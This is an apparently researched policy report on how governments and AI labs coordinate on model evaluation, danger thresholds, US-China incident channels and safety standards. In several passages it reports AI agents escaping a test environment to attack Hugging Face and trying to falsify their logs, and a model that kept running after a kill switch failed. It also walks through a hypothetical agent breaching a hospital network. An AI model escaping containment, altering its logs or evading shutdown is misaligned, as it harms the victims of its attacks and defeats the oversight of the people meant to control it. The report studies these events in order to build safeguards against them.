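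Suppose two institutes give the same model 100 hacking puzzles, of which 30 are easy, 40 are medium and 30 are hard. On each attempt, the model has a 90% chance of solving an easy puzzle, a 30% chance of solving a medium one, and no chance of solving a hard one. With one attempt at each puzzle, it should solve 0.9 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 39 on average. The table adds one difference between the institutes at a time.

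| Difference added | Institute A's score | Institute B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 39 |
| Tools: A does not let the model run Python code, which ten medium puzzles require | 36 | 39 |
| Prompt: A does not explain the answer format, so its software misses one correct answer in ten | 32 | 39 |
| Attempts: B allows ten tries and counts a puzzle as solved if any of them works | 32 | 69 |
| Grader: B uses an AI grader that wrongly passes three hard puzzles | 32 | 72 |

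The number of attempts makes the biggest difference. If attempts are independent, the chance of failing a medium puzzle ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so B counts nearly all medium puzzles as solved. If both governments treated a score of 50 as dangerous, A would clear the model but B would judge it dangerous.

The joint exercises suggest that some of these differences are realistic. In one of the real puzzle sets, the two models were inconsistent on about half of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. AI graders were also unreliable. On the fraud and privacy tasks, one disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

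Some of the gap between 32 and 72 comes from mistakes, such as the missed answers and the lenient grader. The number of attempts, though, is a legitimate choice. Ten attempts make sense if the worry is an attacker who can easily keep trying, while one is better for judging a tool that has to work the first time.

A shared protocol would have to specify all of these choices, along with the exact version of the model, how much it may write and whether its safeguards are on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on them, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. Its members agree that evaluators comparing models should always use the same graders and scoring rules. Prompts may differ, because wording that suits one model may hold another back. Evaluators should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from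 another, because a prompt may work only on the questions used to refine it.

The members mostly ask evaluators to record and justify their choices instead of telling them what to choose. Two institutes could follow most of this advice and still publish very different scores, but a reader could see why. That is an improvement, although an outsider could not yet use the guidance to say that a lab had tested its model wrongly.

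### Who shaped the agreement, and what the new name changed

The July guidance grew out of a shorter statement from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed, including that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Few scientists would object to these points, but the members had not settled whether every test should start from an account of how the ability being tested could lead to harm, or how much evaluators should publish when the details might help an attacker.

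The United States strongly influenced the text. Its standards agency, NIST, published draft guidelines on automated tests in early 2026, and the network's guidance refers to that draft throughout. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects much of the work of the agency's own centre. Going first was probably an advantage, as in the laboratory games, and the United States went first even though it had missed two of the three joint exercises.

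At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. American officials added political aims. They wanted the work to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

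The July guidance is narrow. Members wrote it for independent evaluators who run ready-made, automatically graded tests, often for businesses and governments deciding whether to adopt AI. They left out red teaming, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model makes a person better at causing harm, which governments need to judge the risk of a biological attack or a loss of control.

The new name probably explains only part of this. Under the old name, the institutes had started with school maths and had never run a joint test on biological weapons. They plan to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). National institutes still test for severe risks separately. But the new name does make it easier for a member to object that severe risks are outside the network's purpose.

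### Deciding when a result calls for action

Governments have set thresholds for when to look closely at a model, but not for when to stop it. Most of these thresholds use training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

Even these thresholds differ. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶, as did President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the American ones. He admits that compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do if developers find ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute.

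A threshold for action would have to specify what a model must not be able to do, and each lab now writes its own. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies still define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, subject to questions from the AI Office. Bengio and colleagues say agreed thresholds are still missing, and they think even competitors have reason to cooperate on them. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could try to develop them.

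A shared threshold requires a shared test method first, because a limit of 50 can't be applied consistently if one institute's method gives 32 and another's gives 72. Thresholds are also harder to agree on than test methods because they might one day make a lab hold back a model worth billions of dollars, while agreeing on a method doesn't commit anyone to stop work.

### Accepting another country's result

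Drug regulation shows how mutual recognition can work. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories. The American regulator assessed each EU country's inspectors before the arrangement came to cover human medicines from every EU country in 2019. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

For AI, governments could start the same way, by accepting another institute's measurements while drawing their own conclusions. They would need to agree on a protocol, check each other's testing laboratories and decide how to protect companies' secrets. The network has not started on this, and its guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Most of its members also have no approval process that shared measurements could speed up, since few governments outside the EU require a company to pass any test before releasing a model.

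Secrecy is another problem. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian institute, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Other governments would most want to check the tests that involve such details. Institutes could share the details privately, as the three teams did in the first exercise, but that requires trust.

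No arrangement among the network's members would cover China. For *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) worked with a Chinese-led group that wants a system centred on the United Nations. Even without a treaty, Chinese and Western testers could run the same published protocol on the same open model and compare their scores, much as the first three institutes did.

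### Formal standards and company reports

ISO and IEC have made the most progress on standards for how companies manage AI. A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, if an auditor finds that it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and reviews its own work. Anthropic has one, but the certificate does not show whether the company's latest model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a power station.

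The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing specifications for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Once the EU has formally adopted a specification, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The bodies missed their first deadline in 2025, and the EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027. Companies with frontier models rely on the code of practice in the meantime.

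The OECD tried a quicker method for the G7's Hiroshima code. Since February 2025 it has invited companies to answer a common set of questions about how they find risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. It published the first 20 sets of answers in April 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Meta and xAI did not. The other participants included several large Japanese companies and some small firms that do not develop frontier models.

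Readers can compare the reports topic by topic and notice when a company skips a question or gives a vague answer. They cannot use the reports to compare how safe the models are, because companies answer mostly in their own words, choose which tests to mention and do not have to give scores, and the OECD does not audit what they write. The answers would be much more useful if the OECD asked for the model version, the number of attempts and the grader behind each claim.

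### When companies apply EU rules everywhere

Companies can also end up following the same rules without any dialogue between governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one version of this the Brussels effect, in which a company that wants to sell in Europe follows European rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running two systems. Drezner's argument about large markets is similar.

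The AI Act requires frontier labs to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Labs can show compliance by following the code of practice, which EU officials published in July 2025 after consulting companies and independent experts. The code's safety chapter requires a written safety framework, model evaluations and reports of serious incidents.

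These duties should spread more easily than most, because a lab usually trains a model once and tests it before launching it in many countries. Testing only the European version would save the lab little. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code. California has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which resembles the European approach. The July guidance from the institutes' network also mentions the code's rules on evaluation in a footnote.

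But many of the practices came before the code. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 other companies promised to write their own. The code's drafters could borrow from what the labs already did. If they did, the similarity between European rules and company practice is partly due to the labs' influence on the EU.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. These refusals are weak evidence against a worldwide effect, because a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta had also published its own framework for dangerous capabilities five months before the code came out. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would therefore reveal little about what the code changed.

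A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing models from users and companies based in the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules, mainly those on personal data. This is easiest when the product is separate and Europe is a small part of its market. A lab that sells its main model to European businesses would lose much more by withholding it.

The best evidence that the EU's rules have an effect beyond its borders would come from a duty that no lab had followed before the EU imposed it. For example, labs might begin to invite outside evaluators before every release, including releases of models they never offered in Europe. Outsiders would struggle to see this at present, because labs send their full safety reports to the AI Office, and the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

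## How the United States and China talk about AI risk

China does not belong to the institutes' network, so the Chinese and US governments have to talk to each other directly. Since 2024 they have agreed in writing that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but have announced almost nothing about how it will work. Each government publishes its own account of every meeting, and the accounts sometimes differ.

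| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Views exchanged on AI safety; concern about misuse, including by China | Views exchanged on AI risk; UN should lead; objection to US restrictions |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudence with military AI | The same points, the second only in a longer follow-up statement |
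| Washington, 24 September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; channel for SI incidents | "China-US AI Dialogue"; channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent, in an interview) | AI to stay under human control; more cooperation on AI |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated, was just as polite, but each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's.

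The choice of delegates suggests that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. White House and State Department technology officials led the American team. China's foreign ministry put its North America department in charge, with the technical agencies in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on risk.

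Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The White House readout also includes a second point, that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The first Chinese text left this out, but a spokesperson added it less than four hours later in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

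The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had been urging China to match its own pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. In that broader pledge, made in its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Under the Lima promise, if an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a person would still decide whether to fire back, but on false information. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance.

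The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement. The talks may have helped, since GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported Chinese resistance before the agreement. But the United States had made its request before Geneva, and the agreement required little concession from either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

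### The agreements of 2026

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a new dialogue. The White House did not formally announce it at the time, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

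The United States proposed the incident channel on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) notes in *Bessent* that China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". By the end of that week, both governments had announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

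The United States and China disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reports, but kept using "AI" in its own statements, politely declining to adopt the new term. The claim that the two sides agreed on the name therefore comes only from the American side.

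The difference between "SI" and "AI" is mostly symbolic for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for all AI. But researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. If American officials later used it that way, a "channel for SI incidents" would cover much less than a "channel for AI incidents", and the two governments would have announced different agreements.

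The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied the agreement to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile might violate the first version but would be unlikely to violate the last.

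According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This does not confirm the agreement, because it was a proposal and the reported sentence did not mention the military. Until Beijing publishes something more specific, the military promise has much weaker support than the nuclear one.

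Bessent's reported remarks to CNBC did not mention whether the two sides had exchanged testing practices, as he had expected.

### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose an American lab is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from its test environment, enters a Chengdu hospital's network and locks staff out of patient records for two hours. Nobody is hurt. Five things have to happen for a warning to reach China and do some good.

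The lab first has to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. California has a reporting law, but it gives labs up to 15 days in most cases and sends the reports to a state office. It also covers loss of control only when someone is killed or injured, so it might not apply to the Chengdu incident. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators no more than four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, so the hospital would be under more pressure to report quickly, and Beijing could easily learn of the break-in before Washington did.

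The lab may also not know what its agent has done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A channel would therefore need to carry questions from victims as well as warnings from the country the agent came from.

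Next, American officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger, which would clearly include the hospital incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and a two-hour disruption might not qualify. The American proposal of September was about national security, which is even vaguer. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

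Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes, handle calls between the two governments. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. The hospital case could stay with the technical staff. Having a line does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

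The fourth step is to decide what to disclose. Beijing would want to know when the agent got in, what it did, which internet addresses it used and whether it was still running. Washington would not want to reveal how the agent escaped or what else the model could do. But a bare statement that the break-in was an accident might not convince anyone, because an attacker could say the same thing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the evidence matters. Suppose Beijing at first thinks there is a 60% chance that the break-in was deliberate. It expects Washington to send a message after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. Once a message arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate is:

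(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/3

If the message had to include activity logs that the hospital could compare with its own, and this reduced the share of attacks with a convincing false message to 5%, the same calculation would put Beijing's estimate at about 8%. If no message came, the estimate would rise to about 93%, so Washington would have good reason to report even an embarrassing accident. The logs would have to come from systems the agent could not alter, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify theirs.

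Finally, the governments need rules on what the recipient may do with a warning. China could block the addresses, alert other hospitals and ask the lab to shut the agent down. It might also want to publish the details, prosecute the lab or study the logs to improve its own hacking. If Washington expected that, it would hesitate to send another. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

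States have written down such duties before. In one short article of a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The same article required the side that owned the weapon to try to make it harmless.

The published terms of the AI channel don't define an incident or say who would be at each end. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still treated both as open questions. Published accounts of the summit give no sign that the leaders settled either question or the rules on domestic reporting, disclosure and use.

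### What rivals can discuss without helping each other

Some safety knowledge is also useful to a competitor. For example, a method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities helps testers find them and might help a weapons programme use them.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reviews past cooperation on strategic technologies, then considers whether cooperation in each of several areas of safety research could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas are suitable: ways to verify claims about AI systems, and shared protocols for developing and testing them safely.

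The experts were more cautious about joint work on evaluations and shared technical infrastructure. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen may contain details that governments want to keep secret, and a rival that helps build shared software could leave a weakness in it. The experts had no record of safety cooperation between rival AI powers to check these judgements against.

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks and remedies discussed in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents, read in the original languages. It finds considerable overlap on making algorithms more transparent and systems more reliable. This overlap shows where the two countries already use similar language, but not which topics are safe to discuss in detail, since officials who agree that reliability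 matters can still refuse to explain how a particular system fails.

The sensitivity of the exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed would depend on what was shared. Scoring rules and the number of attempts are matters of protocol, but test questions about biology or hacking are much more sensitive.

Chinese specialists have suggested similar starting points. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), recommends technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, work on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic.

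Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for cooperation, and would start with cyberattacks and biology. Bessent has emphasised the same threat. Cooperation may prove harder than either side suggests, because most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models. The two governments can discuss attackers without difficulty until one proposes a limit that mainly affects the other's companies.

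### What track-two dialogue has contributed

Scientists and former officials from both countries kept talking while official talks were stalled. The Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The best-known meetings on severe AI risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, first held in Britain in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants include governance specialists and prominent computer scientists from China and the West, such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

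In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, things no AI system should do or be able to do. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called for national safety authorities that would work together on incident reporting and emergency plans.

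The Beijing wording may have influenced an official text. Two months later, the ministers' statement from the Seoul summit included systems that replicate themselves "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks. The resemblance is close, and Bengio was leading the scientific report for the summits at the time. But Western safety researchers had been testing for self-replication since 2023, so the Seoul drafters could have taken the idea from them. China did not sign the Seoul statement, so any influence on its text did not bring the two governments together.

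Two years after the Venice meeting, the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel. The series of AI break-ins in summer 2026 is a simpler explanation for the agreement than the scientists' influence, because it gave officials an urgent reason of their own. The scientists may still have made the idea familiar, but a researcher would need drafts or interviews to show that officials took it from them.

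The Lima promise is easier to trace, and it goes back to a US government pledge. Track-two participants may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with it, but no public document shows this.

### Building confidence or buying time

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has a similarly limited aim, for each side to explain the dangers it sees and what it can do about them at home.

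This view is strongest when neither side wants a conflict but each might misread the other. Both governments would be better off if they could recognise the hospital break-in as an accident, even while their labs kept competing. The agreement would not require either country to slow down, so it would largely avoid the problem of one side cheating on a promise to do so.

Sceptics in both countries suspect that the talks serve other purposes. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared losing its lead, and they expected more American controls to follow. New chip restrictions did come three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump said in May that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Michael Kratsios later warned that dialogue must not drift towards the global governance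 he had rejected in New Delhi.

The channel could still be useful if the governments had mixed motives. A government that wanted only to appear cooperative could hold summits indefinitely, but it would have little reason to require incident reports from its own companies or pay to staff an office at night. Those steps would be better evidence that it intended to cooperate than another statement, and outsiders could observe at least some of them.

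The two sides also have to choose between a fixed red line and graded levels of risk. A red line is easy to explain, and everyone knows what crossing it means. But rivals may never agree on where to draw it, and it gives officials no guidance about less serious risks.

China's national emergency plan for cybersecurity has long sorted incidents into four levels with different responses. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, applies the same idea to AI models, using three zones. Developers release a model in the green zone with normal monitoring, add safeguards and limit access in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment in the red zone. The framework keeps a red line but also requires developers to act before a model reaches it.

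Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He wants red lines that both sides can accept, supported by detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk.

Graded levels would work well for an incident channel. The governments could agree to report an AI agent that only enters a foreign network in a monthly summary, to hold a call between technical offices within a day if an agent disrupts a hospital, and to notify leaders at once of anything affecting nuclear systems. A government could grade its own accidents one level too low, so victims would need the right to challenge the grade, and the levels would have to depend on facts both sides can see, such as how long the hospital lost access to its records.

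## How competing AI companies coordinate on safety

An incident channel between governments works only if the lab involved reports what happened. Labs can also warn one another directly, and their engineers often understand a rival's problem faster than officials would. How much they share depends largely on how much it would hurt them commercially.

### What rivals can share, and what it costs

| What labs share | Cost to the lab that shares | Example |
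|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Very little, because the same attackers target everyone | Warnings about attempts to copy models |
| Test methods | Staff time, and a rival may find a weakness | Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Incident reports | Embarrassment, lost customers, possible lawsuits | Reports on the attack on Hugging Face |
| Danger thresholds | Freedom to decide later whether to release a model | None in common so far |
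| Pace of development | Revenue, and perhaps a place at the frontier | Public support for a slowdown in September 2026 |

If criminals find wording that gets one chatbot to write malware, they will try it on the others, so every lab wants early warning. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other US technology companies backed a government call to upgrade encryption, in a joint statement that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) describes as rare. Leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an earlier open letter on cyber threats had more than 100 signatories. In both statements the signatories mainly ask other organisations to act, so neither is strong evidence of whether the labs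 would restrain themselves.

Sharing test methods takes more trust. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, some of them unflattering. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing labs test one another's models before release. Labs would give up more under his plan because competitors would see their products before customers did.

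An incident report can help rivals while hurting the company that writes it. On 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Any lab with a similar switch would want to know why it failed, but explaining the failure also gives customers, regulators and lawyers a detailed account of it.

Coordinating on thresholds and pace costs companies the most. A common threshold could one day force a lab to delay a new model. If that model would earn $100 million a week, a twelve-week delay would cost the lab $1.2 billion, and some customers might move to a competitor and stay there.

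*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that labs have reason to stay vague about thresholds because ambiguity helps them when they later bargain with regulators and competitors. Vagueness can also stop labs from cooperating when they want to. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who would rather cooperate.

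Mengesha proposes a registry where labs, cloud providers and public agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. For example, each lab might state what it would do if a rival's model copied itself onto outside servers. The companies could then find gaps and conflicts in the plans before an emergency. This would burden them less than promising to slow down, although a lab would still have to disclose how it makes decisions.

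### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders said they planned to develop technical evaluations and a public library of solutions. The forum now describes its work as identifying best practices, supporting research and helping companies, governments and others share information.

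In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats from attackers, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The members share this information with one another, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they share or whether any member withholds the most useful parts.

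The Forum's public work is mostly short technical papers on subjects such as the parts of a good safety framework, the types of pre-release tests and how to set thresholds. Its founders and philanthropic partners also created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The papers give members a common vocabulary, but members don't have to follow them, and the Forum does not test models or penalise anyone.

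### Three safety frameworks and one biological risk

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to the results. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counts twelve that had done so.

The table compares the definitions three labs used in 2025 for the point at which a model gives dangerous help to someone who wants a biological weapon.

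| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | CBRN-3 | High | CBRN uplift 1 |
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause extra harm on a severe scale |
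| What the lab must do | Tighten security and release safeguards | Have sufficient safeguards before release | Tighten security and justify its safeguards internally before general release |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacker in similar terms, but their descriptions could lead to different answers. A well-funded group without scientists fits Google DeepMind's description better than Anthropic's, while a biology graduate with no money fits all three. Anthropic's definition also includes using the weapon, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating the threat.

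The labs also act on different evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level. OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, set low enough that a model should reach it before the dangerous level. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for this risk. All three companies were being cautious, but readers comparing their announcements could easily think they had made three different findings.

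A common standard would also have to specify what to compare the model with. OpenAI's definition uses the tools available in 2021. Suppose that, out of 100 novices, 5 can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with those tools, 12 can with the models already on the market, and 15 can with a new model. The new model triples the 2021 success rate, but only three more people succeed with it than with its competitors, a difference that could easily be chance in a trial of this size. If every lab compared its models only with the latest ones on the market, each release might look harmless while the success rate rose steadily.

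Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The argument for this is that one lab's caution does little good if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But if every lab has such a clause, the least careful lab can set the level of safeguards for all of them. A common standard would be most useful here because it could remove the reason for the clause.

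The labs would still have to choose a numerical threshold and decide who applies it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but readers can check its criticism against the published frameworks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five labs' frameworks with international risk management standards, which reflect decades of practice in other industries and are regularly reviewed.

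### The push for a standards body in 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before public release. He thought it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs scarce experts and a great deal of compute.

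Employees of AI companies added to the pressure with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a similar warning a few days later.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He cited the attack on Hugging Face, the danger from large groups of misaligned agents, and AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Amodei proposed three steps:

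1. Labs give outside evaluators permanent access so that they can check safety measures.
2. Frontier labs coordinate on common safety standards.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Hassabis and Musk endorsed the essay. Their posts included no schedule for slowing down, so access for evaluators was the only promise that outsiders could check.

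The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body when the essay appeared. On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, unnamed people described a much more detailed plan to The Information.

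| | What companies have said publicly | What unnamed people told The Information |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | OpenAI is working on a body with Google and Anthropic | Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA); launch by early 2027 |
| Tasks | Hassabis proposed tests before public release | Support outside testing, set rules for incident reports, spell out how labs meet earlier pledges, approve auditors |
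| Government's role | Hassabis wanted US backing | No government oversight |
| Leaders | None announced | Candidates include former officials from the Trump and Biden administrations |
| Members | None announced beyond the three | Rules undecided; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, relays The Information's reporting and gives the fullest public account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety organization. The companies had first sought a framework with the US government, and the White House drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. White House officials then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

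The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has enough resources to test increasingly complex models. SAFA's tests could add to the centre's or duplicate them. SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models, and so which companies have to follow its standards. As Stan notes, nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke those standards.

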